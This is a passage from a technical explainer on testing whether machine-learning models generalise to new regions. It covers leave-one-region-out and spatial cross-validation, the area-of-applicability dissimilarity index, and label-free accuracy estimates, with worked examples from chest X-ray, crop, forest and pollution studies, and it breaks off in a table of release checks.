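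Like the concept vector for the tag, v can contain some information about the disease. Suppose one activation is 10 points higher in sick patients and has nothing to do with the hospital. Its average would still differ by 3.3 points between Mount Sinai and NIH because their disease rates differ, and removing the difference between the hospitals would remove part of the evidence for pneumonia. Here too, working within a single class avoids the simplest form of this error. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely remove information about the site without bias, because patients at different centres also differ in medically relevant ways.

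The evidence on such repairs is mixed. Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear layer to keep a probe from detecting JPEG settings while changing the activations as little as possible. The layer reduced the interference and left ordinary accuracy the same or slightly higher. For pathology models, BIFOLD reports that corrections after training substantially reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them. Filiot and colleagues offer a possible reason. Switching scanners seems to shift all activations by roughly the same amount, which would be easy to subtract, but their fine-tuned model had learned to ignore the scanner much earlier in the network.

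The strongest follow-up is to balance the disease rates across sites and retrain, as Zech and colleagues did. If the internal score drops sharply, the original model was probably using the site. Balancing can require discarding most of a site's data, though. To match Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2% while keeping every NIH image with pneumonia, a team would have to cut NIH's 112,120 images to about 4,000. Some of the drop could then come from having less data, so the team should also train a model on an unbalanced set of the same size.

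Balancing is impossible if all the sick cases come from one place and all the healthy ones from another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models on such data. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues trained a network on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and images of other pneumonia from NIH. It had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere, even though the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs.

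They then took both groups from the same regional health system in Spain, where one team had prepared all the images. The AUC was 0.96 on new images from that system and 0.63 on images from elsewhere, which was better but still poor. The two groups still differed in at least one irrelevant way, because the images of other pneumonia dated from before the pandemic.

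## Holding out whole regions

Ben Ahmed and colleagues discovered their COVID-19 network's failure only when they tested it on images from elsewhere. A team with labelled data from several regions can run a held-out-region test before release. The test works for any kind of model and doesn't require access to its internals or suspicion of a particular cue.

### Leave-one-region-out testing

A single held-out region gives a single score, which may depend heavily on the choice of region. Leave-one-region-out testing gives each region a turn:

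1. Label every case with its region.
2. Set aside all the cases from one region.
3. Train on the rest. Every step that learns from data, such as scaling the measurements, filling in missing values or choosing between versions of the model, uses only the remaining regions.
4. Score the model on the region set aside.
5. Repeat for each region, and report every score along with the average.

The team then usually trains a final model on all the regions and releases that one. The scores therefore describe the training method, and the released model can behave differently. With the hospital tag and the lung sign, the test gives:

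| Held out | Trained on | Feature the model uses | Internal accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | Tag | 95% | 50% |
| A | B | Lung sign | 80% | 80% |

In a training set with equal numbers of patients from A and B, the tag agrees with the label in only 72.5% of cases, so the most accurate rule follows the sign. The final model would be right 80% of the time in both hospitals, although the held-out scores average 65%. The held-out score of 50% is still a useful warning, because it shows that this training method will rely on a tag whenever the tag predicts the label better than the sign does in the training data.

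A low held-out score can also mean that the region is harder for any model, perhaps because its labels are less reliable. To separate the two explanations, the team can train a second model on the same number of cases from the held-out region and test both models on the same cases. Only the difference between their scores is due to poor transfer.

### Why random splits flatter maps

Models that produce maps, for example of forest biomass or soil, are often trained on measurements at scattered points, with no ready-made regions to hold out. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. Two forest plots a kilometre apart usually have similar soil, rainfall and logging history. A random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model can score well by reproducing the value from the nearby training plot.

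Suppose the correlation between the biomass of two plots d kilometres apart is exp(−d/50), and a model uses only the value at the nearest training plot. The best linear prediction then has an R² (the share of variance explained) equal to the square of that correlation. R² is 0.82 at 5 km from the nearest training plot, 0.37 at 25 km, and 0.02 at 100 km. Testing on a random split of tightly clustered plots would give an R² of about 0.82, even if most of the map is 100 km from any plot.

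The effect can be large in real data. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation with a random split, but it explained very little with splits that kept the test data away from the training data. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, report that R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the split. They also cite two global maps that Ludwig and colleagues re-examined in 2023. For the abundance of nematodes (tiny worms), R² was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones. For specific leaf area, a measure of how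 thin leaves are, it was 0.62 and 0.30, respectively.

Spatial block cross-validation is leave-one-region-out testing with artificial regions. The team divides the map into squares, or groups the points by their coordinates, then assigns the resulting blocks to a handful of folds and holds out each fold in turn. Points on either side of a block's edge are still neighbours, so some teams also remove training points within a fixed distance of the test block. Buffered leave-one-out testing tests one point at a time and removes all training points within a set radius, usually the distance at which autocorrelation fades. *Package 'blockCV'* (2026), the manual for a free software package, covers both blocks and buffers.

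The held-out blocks should follow whatever makes cases alike. Floods travel along rivers, so a square block may leave the same river in both the training and test data. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.978 for a flood model in the Indian Himalaya that uses the connections between valleys, compared with 0.881 for the best model without them. But the paper describes its five folds as river basins in some passages and as clusters of coordinates in others. Only splitting by river basin would reliably keep a whole river out of training, so it is unclear how demanding the test was.

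### The case against spatial splits

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that spatial splits overstate a map's error. A map's accuracy is an average over all its cells, including the many that are close to training points, but a spatial split tests only distant cells. The best way to estimate accuracy is to measure the true values at randomly chosen cells and compare them with the map. ThePROPORTION of cells near training points will be about the same in the sample as in the whole map, so autocorrelation does not bias the estimate.

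To demonstrate this, they treated an existing biomass map of a 928 km by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin as the truth, so that they could calculate any model's real error and compare it with the estimates. They drew 500 training cells in a regular, random or clustered layout and trained a random forest on 28 predictors such as climate and soil. They repeated this 500 times for each layout.

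Random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly for the regular and random layouts but underestimated it for the clustered one. Cross-validation with blocks or buffers overestimated the error for all three layouts, and the overestimate was severe with buffers.

The size of the buffer explains much of this. Wadoux and colleagues set the radius at 350 km, slightly more than the range of autocorrelation, following the procedure of Ploton and colleagues. With 500 randomly placed training cells, the average cell on this map is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. The buffered test therefore measured predictions at more than twelve times the usual distance from training data. For a test point in the middle of the map, the buffer also removed about a quarter of the area from training, along with any environmental conditions found only there.

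Wadoux and colleagues see no solution to this problem, because test points close to the training data aren't independent of it and distant ones force the model to extrapolate. They recommend testing on a new random sample from the mapped area. If that isn't possible, they consider random cross-validation useful unless the data are clustered.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer agree that a random sample of the prediction area is best, and that random splits overstate a model's performance when the data are clustered. But they think the goal should be a test as difficult as the predictions the model will have to make, rather than independence. They consider distance to the nearest training point a reasonable measure of that difficulty. Test distances should therefore be short if the model will fill small gaps between evenly spread points, and long if it will predict for a distant area. Extrapolation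 during the test is appropriate in the second case.

The objection that spatial splits are too pessimistic applies less to a release in a new region. Wadoux and colleagues tested models on the area that supplied their training data. A model released in another country will make predictions far from its training points, so a spatial split's pessimistic estimate may be justified there.

### Matching the distances

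*kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) turns this principle into an algorithm called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching. The algorithm takes the coordinates of the training points, the area where the model will be used, and the number of folds, k.

1. Spread points over the area of use and measure the distance from each to its nearest training point. Let G(r) be the share of these distances that are at most r.
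2. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest fellow training point.
3. Run a statistical test of whether the distances in step 2 tend to be shorter than those in step 1. If they don't, the training points aren't clustered, and ordinary random folds will do.
4. Otherwise, group the training points into q clusters by location, and merge the clusters into k folds so that neighbouring clusters tend to land in different folds. Do this for 100 values of q, from a few large clusters to many small ones.
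5. For each candidate set of folds, measure the distance from every point to the nearest training point outside its own fold. Let G*(r) be the share of these distances that are at most r.
6. Choose the folds with the smallest mismatch W = ∫ |G*(r) − G(r)| dr.
7. Train and test with those folds, and calculate the score from all the held-out predictions together, because the folds can differ in size.

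For two equally long lists of distances, W is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both lists are sorted. Suppose four places where the model will be used are 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from the nearest training point. Random folds give test distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5 km, so W is (8 + 17 + 26 + 35)/4 = 21.5 km. Large blocks give 60, 70, 80 and 90 km, so W is 50 km. Medium-sized clusters give 8, 18, 33 and 45 km, so W is 3 km. The algorithm chooses the medium-sized clusters because they have the smallest W.

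In a simulation of an imaginary species on the Iberian Peninsula, these folds gave fairly reliable error estimates for five layouts of 100 training points, from regular to strongly clustered. The estimates tended to be better when W was smaller, and W accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in how far off they were. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, W accounted for only 28%, and the method underestimated the error for the most clustered layout. Distance on the map appears to be an imperfect measure of how hard prediction is across a whole continent, because two places equally far from the training data can have very different climates.

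The method is fast enough for routine use. For 4,000 clustered training points, it took 1.2 minutes, while an earlier version that held out one point at a time took 4.8 days. The researchers advise at least ten folds for evenly spread data. For strongly clustered data, they suggest four or five, because two folds can match the distances well but leave out so much training data that the model looks worse than it is.

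Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer then repeated the Amazon experiment with the same 28 predictors, 100 repetitions and four layouts of training points: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and entirely outside the area to predict. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three layouts. Random splits were too optimistic when the sampling left gaps, and block splits were too pessimistic when the points were random or nearly random. When the model had to predict for a separate area, every kind of cross-validation was too optimistic, including distance matching and blocks.

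That last result matters most for a release in a new region, because rearranging the training data can produce longer distances but not a climate or landscape that the data don't contain. The researchers recommend restricting the map to its area of applicability, where the inputs are similar enough to the training data for the measured accuracy to apply. A held-out score is likely to be too high if the new region differs more from the training regions than those regions differ from one another.

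### Crops in another county and on another continent

A study of crop maps shows how much the result can depend on which region a team holds out. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that condenses a year of satellite and other data into an embedding of 64 numbers for every 10-metre square. They compared the embeddings with short lists of hand-made features, including one that described how green a field gets and when, and another that described a wave fitted to its seasonal cycle.

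They first trained random forests on four US counties and tested them on a fifth, rotating through all five. They then trained on US fields and tested on much smaller fields in India, and the reverse, using only maize, rice and wheat, the three crops common to both data sets. The scores are macro F1, the average of the crops' F1 scores, which runs from 0 to 1. A crop's F1 is high only if the model finds most fields of that crop and is usually right when it names the crop.

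| Features | Held-out US county | Within the US | US to India | India to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Greenness | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Seasonal wave | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The first column covers up to four crops and the others cover three, so the drop between columns is only approximate, but the ranking is clear. The embeddings were far ahead in every held-out county and far behind in India. A team that held out only counties would have chosen the features that transferred worse to another continent.

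The scores in the second column come from random splits and partly reflect location. A classifier given only the county name, with no satellite data, scored 0.71 because 98% of the US rice fields were in one county and 96% of the wheat fields were in another. The county name does not help classify fields in a held-out county.

In one of Goyal and colleagues' runs, the embedding model trained in the US labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, and the one trained in India labelled every US field as wheat, so neither was distinguishing crops in the other region. Rescaling the features separately in each region did not help. The researchers suspect that the embeddings describe the surrounding landscape as well as the crop.

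The design of the test may have contributed to the low scores. For each Indian field, the researchers averaged the embeddings over a 2.56-hectare window, about 17 times the size of the median field. They also used embeddings for the calendar year 2021, although farmers had sown the crop in late 2020 and harvested it by April, so the embeddings missed the first half of the season and included several months after harvest. The low scores are a reason for caution about reusing this pipeline, but they don't show how well AlphaEarth would transfer if the embeddings better matched the growing season and field size.

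A few local labels were more useful than the whole foreign data set. With 50 labelled Indian fields per crop and no US data, the embeddings scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 when the researchers added the same fields to the US data. When they swapped the regions, the scores were 0.97 and 0.92. Local labels alone did at least as well as the combined data in 27 of 30 comparisons. The 0.97 may again partly reflect location, because two crops each grew almost entirely in one county.

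### Forests and air pollution

The width of the gap between training and test data can change which model looks best. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, mapped old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. They divided the forest parcels into six spatial folds and tested three sources of satellite features: AlphaEarth, a similar model called TESSERA, and ordinary summaries of images from the Sentinel satellites. Their score rises as a model finds more old-growth parcels with fewer false alarms. Guessing would score 0.21, and a perfect model would score 1.

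Without a buffer, TESSERA scored 0.84 and led both the Sentinel summaries and AlphaEarth by 0.08. When the researchers removed training data within 10 km of the test fold, its lead fell to 0.04 over the Sentinel summaries and 0.03 over AlphaEarth, and both 95% intervals included zero. TESSERA may still be slightly better, but a team choosing features for another mountain range would have little reason to prefer it. Even with the buffer, each of the three sources added 0.21 to 0.25 to the score of a model that had only terrain and distance to roads and paths.

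Some models lose little accuracy in a new region. Fox, Agbaje and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Level Near Real-Time Modeling for PM2.5 Pollution Prediction*, built a neural network that estimates fine-particle pollution anywhere in the contiguous United States from readings at monitoring stations. They retrained it without data from Utah, which they chose because it has few monitors, steep terrain and winter weather that traps pollution. On the same Utah test data, R² fell from 0.729 for the model trained on every state to 0.670 for the retrained model, and the average error rose from 1.01 to 1.11 micrograms per cubic metre.

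Comparing two models on the same data removes the effect of Utah being a difficult state. The small loss is also more reassuring in a difficult state than it would be in an easy one. But the researchers held out only Utah, because retraining for every state would have taken too much computing, so the result doesn't show how much the loss varies between states.

### Finding the part of a network that fails

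In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) measured the loss and also tried to locate it within the model. They collected 4,500 aerial images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix on which trained annotators had marked the shadows. Planners use such shadow maps for tasks such as estimating solar power and urban heat. The researchers trained each model on 225 images from each of two cities and tested it on the third. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on 450 images from the third city, the same total number.

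Their score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas as a percentage of the total area the two cover, averaged over shadow and background. At the higher of two image resolutions, holding out the test city lowered the score by 3.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the network. Quadrupling the training images reduced that drop by less than a point. The researchers also tried eight published methods for adapting models to new places, and with six of them the score dropped more on average than with ordinary training.

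To find the cause, they first adjusted the brightness of each test image to match the training cities. This lowered the average score in all nine combinations of network and city, so a simple difference in brightness was not the problem. They then looked at the models' confidence. In the held-out city, confidence was much lower for real shadows but about the same for the background, which means the models mostly missed real shadows and seldom marked background as shadow.

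The last test retrained one part of the network at a time. The encoder turns an image into internal features, and the decoder turns those features into a shadow map. Mittal and colleagues kept one part fixed, reset the other, and retrained it on a quarter of the held-out city's training images. They measured

recovery = (score after retraining − held-out score) / (local model's score − held-out score)

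If the local model scores 80 and retraining raises the held-out score from 70 to 77, the recovery is 0.7. The table gives the results for three networks.

| Network | Recovery from retraining the decoder | Recovery from retraining the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| MAMNet | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| OGLANet | 0.12 | 0.86 |

A team with a small budget for local labels could use this to decide what to retrain. Retraining DINOv3's encoder made its results worse, and a further experiment supports the idea that its problem lies in the decoder. When the researchers trained only the decoder, on top of an encoder that had never been adjusted to any city, the held-out model still trailed the local one by 2.7 to 7.1 points.

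Successfully retraining a part doesn't prove that it was at fault. A new decoder may learn to compensate for poor features from the encoder, and for MAMNet, retraining either part worked. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified a causal mechanism. The gap also changed when they retrained with a different random starting point, with a standard deviation of up to 4.3 points for one combination of network and city, so a single run can be misleading.

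### Explaining a drop with the model's features

A held-out score says how much accuracy a model loses but gives no reason. If the inputs are named features, a team can look for the reason by grouping the held-out cases by each feature and comparing the average prediction with the actual outcome. For the X-ray model trained in region A and tested in B, this gives:

| Patients in B | Average predicted risk | Share with the disease |
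|---|---|---|
| With a tag | 95% | 50% |
| Without a tag | 5% | 50% |
| With the lung sign | 50% | 80% |
| Without the lung sign | 50% | 20% |

Both averages are 50% across all patients, so the overall figures don't reveal the model's errors. The first two rows show that the model relies heavily on the tag, even though the tag is uninformative in B. The last two show that it doesn't use a sign that would have helped.

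The team can confirm this by deleting the tag and repeating the whole test. Internal accuracy in A falls from 95% to 80%, and accuracy in B rises from 50% to 80%. A feature that raises accuracy on the internal test but lowers it in a held-out region is a strong candidate for a spurious cue, or at least one whose meaning changes between regions.

Goyal and colleagues ran a similar test on crop timing. They removed the features that depend on the calendar, such as the date when a field is greenest, and rescaled the rest within each region. The greenness model's score fell from 0.45 to 0.26 in India and from 0.53 to 0.27 in the US. Timing was therefore helping the model transfer between the two countries. It could still cause errors in a third region where farmers plant the same crops in other months.

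A team that deletes features until the score on a held-out region improves has started to fit its model to that region, and the score no longer predicts performance in a new one. The team needs a different, unused region for the final test. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer give the same advice about cross-validation in general, because most environmental studies use it both to choose a model and to report its accuracy.

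### Rules that hold in every tested region

Holding out regions cannot expose a spurious rule that works in all of them. The asthma rule would probably have passed this test because the hospitals shared the practice that produced it.

The Romanian forests may contain a milder example. Old-growth parcels there tend to be higher, steeper and farther from roads than younger ones, probably because loggers could not easily reach them. A model that relied on distance to roads could do well in every block of those mountains, but it would go wrong where someone had replanted a remote valley or built a road to an ancient forest. The model's shape function for distance would show this reliance, and a forester could then judge whether old growth also tends to be far from roads where the team plans to use the model.

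### How many regions are enough

The number of regions limits what the test can prove, however many cases each contains. Goyal and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.85 for the embeddings' average score in held-out counties. They calculated it by resampling fields within the same five counties, so it doesn't account for how the average would vary with different counties. The county scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.083. Treating the counties as a random sample gives an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.94 for the average, and a single new county could plausibly score below 0.6. These estimates are rough, because some counties grew only two or three of the four crops.

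The same limit applies to comparisons between models. The embeddings beat every hand-made feature set in all five counties, but if two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five by chance about 6% of the time. Goyal and colleagues therefore report the count without calling it statistically significant.

A team may record only whether a model passes or fails in each tested region. If the model passes in all n regions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar regions where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

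| Regions tested, all passed | Share of regions where the model could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |

The formula assumes that the tested regions are a random sample of the places where people will use the model. Teams usually have data from the places where it was easiest to collect, such as large teaching hospitals or well-monitored farmland, so the true share could be higher. If only a few regions are available, it makes sense to hold out the one most like the planned place of use and the one that differs most from the rest.

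## Judging a new region that has no labels

A held-out-region test needs labels, and a team often has none from the region where it plans to use its model. Inputs are easier to get. Satellites cover every country, and a hospital can usually export old X-rays long before anyone has checked the diagnoses. With inputs alone, the team can measure how closely the new cases resemble the training data and try to estimate the model's accuracy on them.

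Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, point out that a model's accuracy in a new region cannot be estimated without labels unless we assume something about how the region differs. Suppose two hospitals have identical collections of X-rays, but the tag agrees with the label in 50% of cases at one and 95% at the other. Any method that uses only the images and the model's outputs must give both hospitals the same estimate, although the model, which relies on the tag, is far more accurate at the second.

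The team can make estimates if it assumes something about the shift. Under covariate shift, only the mix of patients changes. If a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 60% of older ones, its accuracy is 84% in a region where 80% of patients are young and 69% in a region where 30% are. Under label shift, only the disease rate changes, and the team can work it out from how often the lung sign appears. If the sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, a hospital that finds it in 26% of X-rays must have a disease rate of 10% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26).

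Reweighting the mix of patients works only if the old data contain every kind of patient found in the new region. The dissimilarity index checks whether they do.

### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, devised the index for models that produce maps. It takes the training inputs, the new inputs and the importance of each feature in the model:

1. Scale each feature by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation there. Call the result z.
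2. Multiply each scaled feature by its importance w, such as its permutation importance.
3. For each new place k, find the distance to the nearest training point: dₖ = minᵢ √[Σⱼ wⱼ²(zₖⱼ − zᵢⱼ)²]
4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training points: DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

An index of 0 means the new place has the same feature values as some training point. An index above 1 means the distance from the new place to its nearest training point is greater than the average distance between training points.

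The area of applicability is the set of places whose index does not exceed a threshold. To set the threshold, the method calculates the index for each training point, using only points in other cross-validation folds as possible neighbours. It then discards values above the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range as outliers and takes the largest remaining value as the threshold. Cross-validation has tested the model only up to about that level of dissimilarity, so the cross-validation score does not measure how well the model performs in places with a higher index.

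The exact cut-off is a convention. In the 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma used the 95th percentile instead.

### A worked example with a spurious cue

Suppose a model predicts forest biomass from rainfall and distance to the nearest road. Rainfall affects how trees grow. Distance to a road predicts biomass in the training region only because loggers there worked near roads. There are four training sites, each in its own fold:

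| Site | Rainfall | Distance to road | Scaled rainfall | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 mm | 17 km | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2,000 mm | 9 km | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 mm | 11 km | −1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 mm | 3 km | −1 | −1.4 |

If both features have an importance of 1, the average distance between two sites is 2.22. Each site is 1.6 from its nearest neighbour, so the threshold is 1.6/2.22, or 0.72. If the model relies mainly on distance to a road, giving it an importance of 4, the average distance rises to 6.19 and the largest distance to a nearest neighbour is 5.2, so the threshold is 0.84. The table shows how the weights affect two new sites.

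| New site | Index with equal weights (threshold 0.72) | Index with road weight of 4 (threshold 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 mm of rain, 9 km from a road | 1.35, outside | 0.48, inside |
| 2,000 mm of rain, 24 km from a road | 0.63, inside | 0.90, outside |

The weighted index correctly excludes the remote site, because this model will make errors where roads are unusually far away. But the index accepts a site with far more rain than any in the training data, because the model makes little use of rainfall and the index therefore gives it little weight.

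The same thing can happen without a spurious cue. In the online tutorial *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, Meyer calculates an artificial outcome from six climate variables and trains a random forest on 20 points in central Europe. Rainfall in the driest month and rainfall in the coldest quarter both get an importance of zero. They appear in the outcome's formula only as divisors in one term, which grows without limit as rainfall in the driest month approaches zero. The index would give no warning of this in a very dry region.

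Before calculating the index, one precaution is to remove features that don't help the model transfer. In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) did this for a map of plant species richness in South America. They started with the best pair of features and added one at a time for as long as the cross-validation score improved, using folds matched to the distances over which the model would have to predict. This kept five of 11 features and raised R² from 0.47 to 0.52, though 0.52 is probably slightly too high because they used the same folds to choose the features. With random splits, R² was 0.71 both with all 11 features and with the five, so that test didn't show the improvement.

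A second precaution is to recalculate the index with weights chosen by an expert, which the software allows. In the forest example, equal weights would have been enough to flag the wet site.

### How the data split changes the area

Field measurements often come in clusters. With a random split, a training point's nearest neighbour in another fold is usually in the same cluster and almost identical to it, so the threshold is very low and the area small. If whole clusters are held out together, that neighbour is farther away, and the threshold, the area and the measured error all increase. A team can therefore report a low error for a small area or a higher error for a larger one, but the low error does not apply to the larger area.

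In simulations, researchers know the true error everywhere, so they can check whether the measured error holds inside the area. The table combines two case studies by Meyer and Pebesma with a second example from Meyer's tutorial. The errors are root mean squared errors, and the two sources use different scales.

| Training points | Split | Measured error | True error inside | True error outside |
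|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, scattered at random | Random | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 500, in 50 clusters | Random | 0.019 | 0.022 | Not given |
| 500, in 50 clusters | By cluster | 0.036 | 0.046 | Not given |
| 75, in 15 clusters (tutorial) | Random | 921 | 1,365 | 3,960 |
| 75, in 15 clusters (tutorial) | By cluster | 2,495 | 3,309 | 10,855 |

Where the sources give both figures, the error outside the area was about three to six times the error inside. The measured error was much closer to the true error inside the area than outside it. Across 972 simulated prediction tasks with randomly placed training points, Meyer and Pebesma found that the two agreed on average inside the area. For clustered data, however, the true error inside the area was 16% to 48% higher than the measured error.

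Linnenbrink and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the Amazon biomass experiment. Every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error in a separate area, but the estimates were closer to the true error when the researchers counted only predictions inside the area of applicability.

The index is less useful for grading places within the area. Meyer and Pebesma used it to predict the size of the error at each place, and across the 972 tasks these predictions explained only 21% of the variation in the true error on average. One reason may be that the index considers only the nearest training point. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2024) note that a place close to one isolated training point can get the same index as a place surrounded by many. They suggest also counting the training points within the threshold distance.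 In their simulations, predictions tended to be better where this count was higher.

For images, a team can measure distances in a neural network's internal representation instead of using named features. But these representations often encode which scanner or hospital produced the image, so a new scanner could make familiar anatomy look unfamiliar.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's outputs in the new region also provide a way to estimate its accuracy there. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated in that region, meaning, for example, that it is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. Decker and colleagues note that it is particularly hard to keep a model calibrated when the data change.

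Average thresholded confidence, the method introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It uses labelled validation cases from the old region to find a confidence threshold t such that

share of validation cases with confidence below t = share of validation cases the model gets wrong

The predicted error in the new region is the share of unlabelled cases there with confidence below a threshold t, which is set so that the number of validation cases below it equals the number the model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, and exactly 100 cases have a confidence below 0.62, so t is 0.62. If 230 of 1,000 cases from the new region are below 0.62, the predicted error is 23% and the predicted accuracy is 77%. The 100 low-confidence validation cases don't have to be the ones the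 model got wrong.

Confidence can be the probability of the model's chosen class, or a score based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The method assumes that the old threshold still works in the new region, but the correct threshold there may be different. The 2022 paper reported that the old threshold worked well for modern neural networks in many settings.

A model's confidence sometimes falls when it fails, as it did for the real shadows that networks missed in held-out US cities. If a model relies on a spurious cue, though, its confidence may not fall, because the cue can be just as clear in the new region.

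### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach is to train two models separately, for instance from different random starting points, and count how often they disagree on unlabelled cases. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 10% of cases, their average error is at least 5%. Cases that both models get wrong raise the average further, but this method can't detect them because the models agree.

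Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that, if we assume the models' votes are calibrated, the rate at which two models from the same training procedure disagree equals the error rate of a single model. Suppose that, for each X-ray in a certain group, 90% of the models the procedure could produce would predict disease, and that 90% of the patients in the group are sick. Two randomly chosen models disagree on a patient with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A single model is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%.

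In 2022, Baek and colleagues extended the idea to shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues had described a pattern in which the accuracies of many models on old and new data lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that where this pattern holds, the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks lie close to the same line. A team can draw the agreement line without labels from the new region, then use it to convert a model's internal accuracy into a predicted accuracy there.

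This can fail, as in the chest X-ray study by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), where the correlation between internal and external accuracy became negative on a large subset of the new collection. A line fitted to the whole collection would mislead a team whose patients resembled that subset. Farajpoor and Narimani warn in their 2026 review, *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, that agreement between models does not establish that they are correct if the models share inputs, labels or structural biases. Two models trained on the same data share both inputs and labels.

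Disagreement between maps is easier to interpret than agreement. Ratsakatika and colleagues compared four existing maps of old-growth or similar forest in the Făgăraș Mountains, and the total area mapped ranged from 20,865 to 64,146 hectares. The maps differ partly because they use different definitions of old growth, but they can't all be accurate for the same definition.

### When familiar inputs give false reassurance

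The hospital tag defeats all of these methods. Every combination of tag and lung sign found in region B also occurs in region A, and the tag is equally common in both. If the model is 95% confident in every prediction, the results in B are:

| Method | Result in region B |
|---|---|
| Dissimilarity index | 0 for every patient, so all are inside the area |
| Confidence | Predicted accuracy of 95%, as in A |
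| Agreement between two tag models | 100% |
| Accuracy once labels arrive | 50% |

The explanation-shift test misses the tag for the same reason, since it uses no labels from B either.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the area of applicability on simulations that calculated the outcome with the same formula everywhere in Europe. The relation between inputs and outcome never changed from place to place, so the simulations could not have exposed cases where the inputs are familiar but the relation has changed. The results show that the method handles unfamiliar inputs well, but not how often such cases occur in real data.

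A missing feature causes the same kind of error. Suppose a biomass model uses only climate data, and a new region has the same climate as the training region but much poorer soil. The index is low throughout the new region, yet the model overestimates biomass there. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the area of applicability doesn't account for factors left out of the model, and they describe being inside it as necessary for reliable predictions but not a guarantee of them. Linnenbrink and colleagues add that distance on the map is still informative in such cases, because a distant region may differ in ways the features don't record. A team should therefore check both how similar the new region's inputs are to the training data and how far the region is from the training points.

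Farajpoor and Narimani likewise treat the area of applicability as a complement to an independent test, not a replacement. Their review covers 137 studies that applied machine learning to floods, wildfires and other hazards. Only 25 used a held-out region for their main result, while 48 used a random split. Sixteen reported uncertainty, and only two of those explicitly calibrated their probabilities.

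The review also includes ten studies that fine-tuned a foundation model trained on satellite archives. Two of them held out a region for the main test. Farajpoor and Narimani point out that the original training archive may contain the held-out region. The original training also complicates the dissimilarity index, because the labelled points used for fine-tuning are only a small part of the model's training data.

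Even a few labels can expose a failure as large as the one in region B. If a team labels 30 randomly chosen cases, a model with 95% accuracy will usually get 28 or 29 right, while a model with 50% accuracy has less than a 0.1% chance of getting 24 or more. The dissimilarity index can help a team decide where to collect more training data, but the test cases should include some inside the area of applicability. Every patient in region B is inside that area, so a team that looked only for cases outside it would find none to label.

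## Choosing checks that fit a release schedule

A release team usually has a few weeks and a limited number of labels, and may not have access to the model's weights, so it can't run every check. The table compares what each check needs and what it can miss. Times marked "est." are rough estimates for a small team whose model trains in a few hours.

| Check | Data needed | Access needed | Labour and computing | Fault it can find | Main blind spot |
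|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label audit by region | Label, region, scanner and date of each case | Training data | Half a day (est.) | Regions or scanners that predict the label | Cues that nobody recorded |
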